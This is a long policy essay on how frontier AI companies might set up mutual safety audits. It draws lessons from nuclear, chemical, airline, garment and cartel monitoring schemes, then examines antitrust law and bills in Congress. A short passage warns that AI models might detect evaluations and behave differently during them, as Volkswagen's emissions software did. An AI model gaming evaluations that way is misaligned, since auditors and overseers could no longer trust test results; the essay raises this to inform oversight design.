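In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal rules, and by December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities had a strong common motive, since another accident at the worst-run plant could have shut down all the others.

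Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since, and it now has 22 members. INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. INPO has a yearly budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, some of them on loan from the utilities.

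In 2010 a typical inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two weeks on the report. INPO now alternates large peer reviews with smaller visits, about two years apart, and monitors each plant's performance data in between.

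The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) scores each nuclear plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps the scores from the public. As of 2010, its president revealed every plant's score to the assembled chief executives once a year, and anyone whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that Michael Morris, then head of American Electric Power, called the chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success. Morris always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

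Utilities face financial pressure as well as peer pressure. INPO gives its reports to the insurer that the utilities jointly own, and a bad report can raise a plant's premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by 2010 none had left. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can take the matter to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility has not reported itself.

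The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how much INPO needs the regulator. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the problems continued for more than two years, until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

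A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 the figure was above 90%, and INPO's latest figure, on a slightly different measure, is 93%. Researchers can't easily tell how much of this improvement to credit to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The figures also measure reliability more directly than the risk of a meltdown. INPO also reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

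### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the code worked and tests whether it reduced pollution.

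Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. For example, it required companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so.

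King and Lenox used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They worked in four steps:

1. They added up each plant's emissions, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals.
2. They estimated how much a plant of that size in that line of business would normally emit.
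3. They measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, but that test estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement.

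The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined. They also found that members tended to be dirtier than other firms in the same line of business. Companies with poor records had the most to gain from joining, because membership made them look like everyone else.

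Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three dangers for schemes of this kind, and Responsible Care was vulnerable to all of them. Companies with poor records may join to hide them (adverse selection), members may do less than they promised because nobody checks (moral hazard), and outsiders may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

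Later estimates were also unfavourable. In several comparisons, members' plants emitted 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their output than they would have outside the programme. However, emissions are only one measure of safety, and later research found fewer chemical accidents at members' plants.

In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors. This made it harder for a company to adopt the code only on paper. But the auditors certify that a company has a working system for setting and pursuing goals, most of which the company still chooses itself. The data that King and Lenox used end in 1996, too early to show whether certification reduced pollution.

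### Airlines

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, so they need to know that their partners are safe. Each airline used to send its own auditors to its partners. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit, a single audit that all of them could rely on. More than 450 airlines are now on its register, and IATA estimates that sharing reports has prevented over 6,400 duplicate audits.

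The reference article *IATA Operational Safety Audit* explains that IATA's members must stay on the audit's register to keep their membership, and that other airlines may join it. IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024) sets out the rules. An airline must correct every fault IATA's auditors find before it can join the register. Registration lasts 24 months, and an airline that has not corrected all the faults found in its next audit by then is removed, unless IATA grants a short extension. IATA can also order an extra audit at any time, at the airline's expense, if it learns of something worrying.

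The audited airline owns the report, and IATA may show it to another airline only with the owner's permission and under a confidentiality agreement. But the register shows when an airline's registration is provisional or suspended, or when IATA has ordered an extra audit. A partner airline can therefore learn of a change without seeing the report. METR's spring pilot had no such register.

In 2025, registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 2.55, according to IATA (2026). Registered airlines had 30 of the year's 51 accidents (IATA 2026, full safety report), but the two rates imply that they also flew nearly 80% of the flights.

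The audit may explain only part of that gap. Turboprop aircraft had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets, and African airlines had about six times the world average. If unregistered airlines fly more turboprops or use more dangerous airports, they would have more accidents even without the audit. Careful airlines may also be more willing to register. IATA runs the audit and compiles the figures, so it has an interest in the comparison.

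### Clothing

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement to inspect the brands' supplier factories. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered over 1,600 factories with about two million workers. Some large American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, instead set up a separate scheme with weaker legal obligations.

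The Bangladesh Accord hired engineers to inspect the factories rather than leaving this to the brands. The engineers checked each building's structure, wiring and fire protection, and published their findings and the progress of repairs for each factory. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the agreement had to stop buying from it. More than a hundred factories lost these customers this way. The brands also had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs.

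The unions could also take a brand to arbitration. They brought two cases in 2016 and settled both. In one, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Brands therefore risked a legal claim, while factories risked losing their customers.

The Bangladesh Accord's first round of inspections found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of these hazards when the first agreement ended in 2018. Most factories had missed their deadlines, and relatively few had finished every repair. The figures don't measure how many lives the repairs saved. In 2020, a new Bangladeshi body took over the inspections. Factory owners share control of it with brands and unions, and some labour groups feared that it would be less independent.

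### Cartels

Each member of a price-fixing cartel can earn more by secretly selling above its agreed quota, so the others need to know how much it has sold. They cannot ask a court or a regulator for help, because the agreement is illegal.

Several European chemical cartels hired AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich, to monitor their members. One was a cartel of producers of organic peroxides, which are used to make plastics, that lasted from 1971 to 1999. AC-Treuhand kept the secret agreement in its safe, collected the producers' sales figures and calculated how far each was above or below its quota. It later did similar work for makers of heat stabilisers, another plastics ingredient. The European Commission fined it in both cases.

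A consultant can only add up the numbers it receives, and a company that has sold more than its quota has a reason to underreport. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows how a cartel can still get honest reports. Companies that report sales above their quotas compensate those that report sales below them, so a company can pay less by hiding some of its sales. But underreporting also lowers the cartel's reported total, and in the model a low total makes the cartel more likely to break up. Each member reports honestly if it would lose more from a break-up than it saves by lying.

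Suppose three producers each have a quota of 100 tonnes. A sells 130 but reports only 100, while B and C accurately report sales of 90 and 80. The reported total is 270 tonnes, but customs records or an estimate of customers' demand may show that the real total was close to 300. B and C would then know that about 30 tonnes went unreported, but not who sold them.

Compensation also kept minor breaches from ending the arrangement. A company that had sold too much could make up for it and stay in the cartel, which is cheaper for everyone than a price war. An agreement that limited the computing power used in training could work similarly, by subtracting any excess from the company's limit for the next quarter.

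Many cartels broke down even though their members could check one another's sales. In some, high prices attracted new producers. For example, Chinese companies took customers from the citric acid cartel of the 1990s. Others ended because one member went to the authorities. The first company to confess can usually escape a fine, and Akzo, a leading member of the organic peroxides cartel, confessed in 2000. An AI safety agreement would not have to be secret, so members could not end it by exposing it, but new competitors could still undermine it.

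### The five schemes compared

| | Who had to join | Who inspected | Who saw the results | Cost of leaving | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (INPO) | All licensed utilities, in practice | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Chief executives and the insurer; the regulator in serious cases | Trouble with insurance and the regulator | Reactors ran far more of the time; no comparison group |
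| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Members of the trade association | At first, nobody from outside | At first, the company and the association | Loss of association membership | Members' emissions did not fall faster |
| Airlines (IATA) | Members of IATA | IATA's auditors | The airline, and others with its permission | Loss of IATA membership; more audits by partners | Fewer accidents per flight, partly for other reasons |
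| Clothing (Bangladesh Accord) | Brands that signed, and their suppliers | Independent engineers | The public | Legal claims for brands; lost customers for factories | About 85% of initial hazards fixed in five years |
| Cartels (AC-Treuhand) | Producers that had agreed quotas | No inspector at first hand; a consultant compiled sales | The other members | A price war | One lasted 28 years; authorities ended it |

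Responsible Care has also lasted for decades, so survival is poor evidence that a scheme works. It may last because it requires little of its members. A disaster doesn't guarantee a strict scheme either, since the nuclear and chemical industries both acted after accidents that damaged every company's reputation. Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. King and Lenox point out that an association can respond to such distrust by improving the industry's image rather than its conduct. The alarming incidents of summer 2026 gave AI companies a reason to make promises, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that weak promises could satisfy the public.

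### What makes a company stay

The nuclear, airline and clothing schemes had a penalty that the other members could impose with little harm to themselves. A utility outside INPO would have had to satisfy its insurer, and a factory that refused repairs lost its customers while the other factories carried on. Members of a cartel could punish a persistent cheat only with a price war that also cost them money, and AI companies that punished a cheat by no longer waiting for their auditors would be in much the same position.

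Customers could penalize a company more cheaply by refusing to buy from it after it left the agreement. This worked in Bangladesh partly because the brands had more than 1,600 factories to choose from. A business that wants one of the best AI models has only a few suppliers, and it may have built its software around one of them. Customers would find it much easier to drop a small developer than Google or OpenAI. A shared insurer might have more influence, but AI companies would first have to depend on one as heavily as nuclear utilities do on theirs.

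The airline audit also rewards companies for taking part. A registered airline saves time because its partners accept one report in place of their own inspections, and it benefits even though some airlines never register. AI companies could save time in the same way if governments, insurers and large customers accepted one thorough audit instead of each asking its own questions. This would give each company another reason to take part that does not depend on what rivals do.

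Peer pressure should be easier among frontier AI companies because there are so few of them. The chief executives of INPO's member utilities can all meet in one room, and the heads of six AI companies could do so even more easily. But most American utilities had local monopolies in 1979, so a plant's bad score did not help another utility win its customers. OpenAI could gain from a bad finding about Anthropic, and might prefer to publicise it rather than help Anthropic fix the problem. INPO reports that utilities have kept sharing safety information even where they now compete. That is encouraging, although they had cooperated for years before they began competing.

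A body with INPO's budget would cost six AI companies only about $18 million a year each.

### What inspectors can check

Inspectors do better when they have specific standards to check against. An engineer in Bangladesh could check whether a fire door opened or a column was strong enough, and IATA's auditors work from a detailed manual. Under Responsible Care there was little to check, because each company set its own targets. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection. Nearly all had specific standards, and in every one auditors had some way to see confidential information. Outside auditors of AI have often had neither specific standards nor a way to see confidential information.

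The White House Accord goes further than Responsible Care did at first, because it requires an outside auditor. But its signatories, like the chemical companies, set their own standards and do not have to share their audit results. They could at least copy the airlines' register, so that all six would know immediately if an audit had failed or stopped, even if the report stayed private.

INPO offers one way to inspect when standards are unsettled. It discourages box-ticking, and its inspectors judge a plant against the best practice they have seen elsewhere. This could suit questions about AI that no fixed test can answer, such as whether a company takes its staff's warnings seriously. But INPO's inspectors have decades of experience with a small number of reactor designs, whereas few people have worked inside several frontier AI companies, and the methods they learned there may soon be out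 of date.

AI companies would also find it hard to lend one another inspectors the way utilities do. An engineer visiting another utility's nuclear plant learns little that would hurt its owner, but a Google engineer could learn a great deal from three weeks inside OpenAI. An outside consultant such as AC-Treuhand is a closer model for an auditor that compares the companies' records of computing power. Chip makers' delivery records could serve the same purpose as the market total in a cartel, and would be more useful because a chip maker knows which company bought each chip.

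### How often they need to check

The older schemes are slow by AI standards. Airlines go up to two years between audits, and a newly audited airline must resolve the auditors' findings within a year to join the register. Many factories in Bangladesh took more than five years to finish their repairs. These intervals make sense for aircraft and buildings, which change little from year to year, but a frontier AI company replaces its models several times in two years.

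INPO has already moved partway towards faster checks. Since 2014 it has reviewed plants' data between inspections, and it now sends the managers of each American plant a summary of the plant's performance twice a quarter. It pays most attention to the plants that seem most likely to get worse. An AI auditor could use the same approach to decide which company or training run to examine next. But it would need reliable data from inside each company, and AI companies have not yet agreed on what to record. INPO can count on its members to report equipment failures because they have done so for decades and the regulator requires many of the same reports.

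IATA's power to order an extra audit would be easier to copy, and would suit the reviews that Brundage and colleagues want after a new model or a serious incident. Airlines must report major changes to IATA, and one that fails to do so is more likely to face an extra audit. AI companies would need a similar rule, because an auditor who visits only twice a year would otherwise rely on the company to volunteer that something had changed.

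## Does competition law allow it, and could law stop a company leaving?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists partly to stop cartels like the ones AC-Treuhand monitored. A shared auditing agreement has some of the same features, since competitors accept a common rule, an outsider checks their records, and the others may punish a company that breaks the rule. The audits that AI companies have promised so far are probably lawful in both the United States and the European Union. The legal risk comes mainly from what companies might add to those audits, especially a promise to hold back their own products when a rival fails a test.

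### How American courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal *per se*. A plaintiff then has to prove only that the competitors made the agreement, and the court does not consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

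The choice between these tests often decides the case. Suppose six companies agree to hold back each new model for six weeks while auditors examine it. If a court treats the delay as a limit on output, the companies lose as soon as the plaintiff proves the agreement. Under the rule of reason, they can argue that the audits help buyers choose, because buyers cannot judge a model's safety themselves.

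The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue under it, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A friendly administration in Washington therefore cannot protect the companies by itself.

### Hiring auditors and agreeing on a standard

A company runs almost no risk by hiring its own auditor, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as an agreement in itself. The Accord is a joint undertaking, but it restrains very little trade because each company still decides what to release and when.

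Public offers to rivals are slightly riskier, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, which had offered its main rival a truce on prices during a call with financial analysts. Anthropic's offer in June 2026 to pause if others did was also public and conditional, but it concerned public safety rather than advertising prices.

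A common audit standard is an agreement, but courts normally judge standards by the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment to organisations that develop standards. It also caps any damages they owe at the actual loss if they notify the government of their work. These protections cover the organisation but not the companies that take part in its work.

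Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages, before they were tripled, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. A large AI company could similarly promote a standard that only its own kind of monitoring system could pass. An AI standards body would be safer, legally and otherwise, if people with no stake in the market held the deciding votes.

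### Sharing what auditors find

Competition law usually allows rivals to tell one another that a training method produces deceptive models, or that a certain attack defeats a safety filter. Exchanging release dates, prices or plans for particular customers is much riskier, because each company could then compete less hard without any explicit agreement. The two kinds of information are hard to separate when a company gives a rival access to an unreleased model. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's public models in 2025.

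An auditor can pass on warnings about dangers while leaving out the commercial details. But using an auditor doesn't protect the companies if they exchange those details through it, since a court can find that competitors conspired through a go-between.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had a voluntary information-sharing arrangement since March 2025 but have published few details of how it works. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes plans for a separate centre through which AI companies would exchange information about security threats. An auditor's warnings could reach other companies through either one, though neither would replace an audit.

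### Refusing to deal with a company that stays out

If participants jointly cut a company off from customers or suppliers to punish it for refusing audits, they risk an illegal boycott. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange after it ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members, but that did not excuse how it treated an outsider.

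Later courts have been more lenient when a group expels a member that can still compete without membership. An AI company could probably still compete if it lost its place on a register of audited developers, but it could not compete without a supply of chips. Nvidia is one of the Accord's six signatories, and if they agreed that it would sell chips only to participants, they would risk a lawsuit.

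The participants can publish which companies have passed an audit and let each customer decide independently how to respond. A government can also refuse to buy from unaudited companies. Both options are legally safer than jointly asking large customers to avoid those companies. If the participants want to expel a company from the agreement, they should at least tell it why and let it reply.

### Promising to pause when a rival fails

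If companies agree with each other that all of them will stop work whenever one company's model fails a test, they are agreeing to limit output, and a court may well find that illegal *per se*. Felstead examines whether a mutual auditor would change this. Each company would sign its own contract with the auditor, but one company would still have to stop work because another's model had failed, so the contracts could function as a coordinated limit on output.

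In his 2025 paper, Felstead sees an arguable case for applying the rule of reason to such an agreement if the auditor is independent and its tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. He compares the arrangement to college sport, where teams must agree on rules to hold a competition at all. The comparison is rather weak, because AI companies already sell their models without agreeing on anything. In the case he cites, the Supreme Court also ruled against the National Collegiate Athletic Association, whose rules were at issue, even though it applied the rule of reason.

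In his June 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead also calls the mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement. The paper had said that most safety collaboration would perhaps survive the rule of reason, but in the article he doubts that a court would accept safety as a justification for a pause. He cites a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. The two positions are compatible, because the paper discussed collaboration in general and the article discusses only pauses, but a lawyer who read the article would give more cautious advice.

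The two pieces also emphasise different remedies. The paper proposes amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so that it allows pauses with narrow safety triggers, a time limit and outside review. The article says the cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

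An agreement only to audit is easier to defend than an agreement to pause. The engineers argued that competition was dangerous, whereas AI companies could argue that audits improve competition by giving buyers reliable information about safety. This argument weakens the longer the audits take, because companies that agree to wait for a verdict are also agreeing to a delay.

Felstead points out that in any serious agreement, the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove to a court that the companies have an agreement and what its terms are. Because the understanding behind the Accord is vague, it is safer legally but a weak basis for mutual trust.

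### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, so triple damages could be very large.

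The plaintiffs based their complaint on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

Four executives can express similar views on the same day without having agreed to anything, so their public statements may not be enough to prove an agreement. But the companies had also been talking in private. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as saying that OpenAI had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The plaintiffs will want any notes from those talks, though the talks may have been lawful.

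Although the complaint challenges a slowdown rather than audits, the companies' lawyers are likely to advise them to keep audits separate from any slowdown and to avoid stating in writing that one company's audits depend on another's. This could be one reason no company has openly made its pledge conditional.

### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

The U.S. Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines for companies working with competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and were still revising them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies to cover AI safety specifically. The agencies do not appear to have published anything final by early December.

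A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to say. A letter saying it does not intend to sue describes only its present intention and does not bind private plaintiffs. Such a letter would still be useful for a shared audit standard, and the companies are partly responsible for the lack of one, since they are free to ask.

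The companies have instead sought a broad exemption from competition law for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Earlier in the year, senators put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no such exemption appears to have become law.

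A separate bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks is also narrow. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), it responds mainly to Chinese efforts to copy American models, and would give developers a defence if they collaborate in good faith exclusively to address a covered AI security risk. Schnabel and Crane (2026), who support the bill, compare it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* to the protection Congress gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. A company could still be sued, and would then have to prove in court that it qualified for the defence. The bill might help an auditor warn several companies about the same attack, but it would be unlikely to cover a general promise to slow down.

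The president could also use Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further work. Using Section 708 would require an administration that wanted the agreement, and the current one does not seem to.

Most antitrust experts on a panel convened by the Chamber of Commerce in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one respondent thinks a standards organisation could address safety within existing law, while another warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over an exemption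 suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That seems right for audits, and the exemption matters mainly to companies that want to agree on pace.

### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or by their effect. An agreement to limit output usually falls into the first group, which resembles the American *per se* category. But European companies can still defend such an agreement by proving that it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. EU regulators would therefore be more likely to consider a defense of a narrow pause after a dangerous test result than an American court applying the *per se* rule would be.

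The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat most standards as harmless if anyone can take part in writing them, the process is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. A shared auditing agreement would require participants to comply, so it would not qualify for this protection and the Commission would examine its effects. The Commission's exemption for joint research would probably not help, because it generally excludes competitors whose combined market share exceeds 25%.

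In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The three companies had lawfully developed the technology together, but they had also agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would run the same risk if they promised not to exceed a common safety standard or not to advertise better results, so the standard has to be a minimum.

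Europe's highest court also ruled in 2015 that AC-Treuhand was liable for the chemical cartels it had assisted, although it sold no chemicals itself. A shared auditor that told companies when to stop work could therefore be liable along with them. The European Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on AI safety agreements in 2026, but companies can ask it for an informal letter on a new question.

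### What would make leaving costly

Four arrangements could make a company pay for leaving:

| Arrangement | What the company loses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Some of its reputation | Customers, staff and the press |
| Binding contract | Damages | A court or arbitrator |
| Standards body with legal backing | Its right to sell frontier models | The body, under a government agency |
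| Statute | Fines, or permission to release a model | A regulator and the courts |

A company with a plausible excuse can abandon a voluntary pledge with little penalty. Breaking a contract could carry a much larger one. In the four-company example with t = 4, a company that refuses audits while the others accept gains 1, and each of its three rivals loses 5. If it had to compensate them fully, it would pay 15. Even with only a one in ten chance of being caught, it would expect to pay 1.5, which is more than it would gain by cheating.

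If a company left the agreement, the others would struggle to prove how much they had lost, because it is hard to put a value on something like a six-week lead. The companies could set the amount in the contract, but American courts enforce such a term only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss and not a punishment. They could also deposit money with a third party in advance and let an arbitrator award it within weeks, because a court judgment in 2029 would hardly deter a company that expects to win the race in 2027. A company that expected to win permanently might still leave and pay any realistic sum.

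A company that wants to leave could also argue that the contract violated competition law from the start. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, and European law makes them void. The companies should therefore put the duty to admit auditors and any duty to pause in separate contracts, so that the auditing contract survives if a court strikes down the one on pausing.

### A regulator run by the industry

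In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body for AI, and their talks began before Amodei published his essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

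FINRA writes rules, inspects more than 3,000 firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A broker that refuses to hand over information can lose the right to work in the industry. But FINRA has this power only because Congress requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. This supervision also protects FINRA from much antitrust litigation.

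Six AI companies could now create an organisation with FINRA's structure, but it would not have FINRA's powers. Without a law to stop it, a company that disliked an inspection could resign and keep selling its models, losing only its certificate. If the others tried to make that loss more painful, they would again face the problem of boycotts.

A private body can pay salaries closer to those at AI companies than a government agency can, and it can change its rules faster than Congress can change the law. But Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), and says Congress should act. She was criticising the Accord, which has no regulator behind it. Her criticism applies less to a body whose rules a federal agency must approve.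 Such a body would have six dominant members, though, so they could control it more easily than FINRA's members can control FINRA.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act. It was introduced as a separate bill in the House in July, with support from both parties, and proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

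By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

| Proposal | Evaluation | Power over companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits in the July version; evaluations under a new regulator in the revised one | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised; not law |
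| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new regulator | Advanced models need approval before release | Senate proposal from Adam Schiff; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Government can block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Each bill would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a mutual auditor. Its evaluators would all work for the government, which could compare their findings across companies and require every company to respond. The act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

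Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and the pace holds, the company would by then have made further progress equal to three years at its earlier rate. A voluntary agreement would have to cover the period before the measures start.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and generally calls for independent outside evaluators as well. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it must still obey the Act. A company that stays out of a voluntary scheme in Europe therefore still faces some scrutiny.

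### What a law can and cannot fix

If the law required AI companies to accept audits, each American company would know that its American rivals had to accept them too, so it would no longer need to be 79% or 87% sure of each one. If the penalty for refusing exceeded the gain from refusing, the companies would also no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma. A company could still lobby for repeal or challenge the law in court, but its rivals would see it doing so, and the audits would continue in the meantime.

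Compulsory tests can still be unreliable. Car makers must pass emissions tests by law, but until 2015 Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. The fraud affected about 11 million vehicles. Compulsory AI audits would have the same problem with models that detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, which could happen without anyone programming them to do so.

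Forcing a company to accept audits also doesn't reveal work it hasn't declared. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran an enormous fraud through an investment advisory business outside their authority. The SEC, which did have authority over that business, missed the fraud too. A law can help by giving auditors a right to see purchase records, protecting employees who report hidden projects and making false statements a crime, but auditors still have to know where to look.

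National law also has limited reach over foreign companies. A country can require audits of any model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, which gives a large market such as the EU some influence abroad. It has much less influence over a model that a foreign company uses only internally or publishes for anyone to download. If American law required slow audits, American companies would face delays that a Chinese competitor could avoid. A treaty could address this, but it would raise the same questions about trust and verification, and governments have more to hide than companies do.

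### Who would write the rules

The large companies could use any of these arrangements to burden smaller ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Sacks has made the same charge of regulatory capture, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

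The concern is reasonable, since a $1 million audit would cost 5% of revenue for a company that earns $20 million a year, but 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. Uncertain rules add to the burden. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told the antitrust agencies that small companies may abandon even lawful collaboration because they cannot afford an investigation. The firm has a financial interest in lighter rules, but its point about legal costs is hard to deny.

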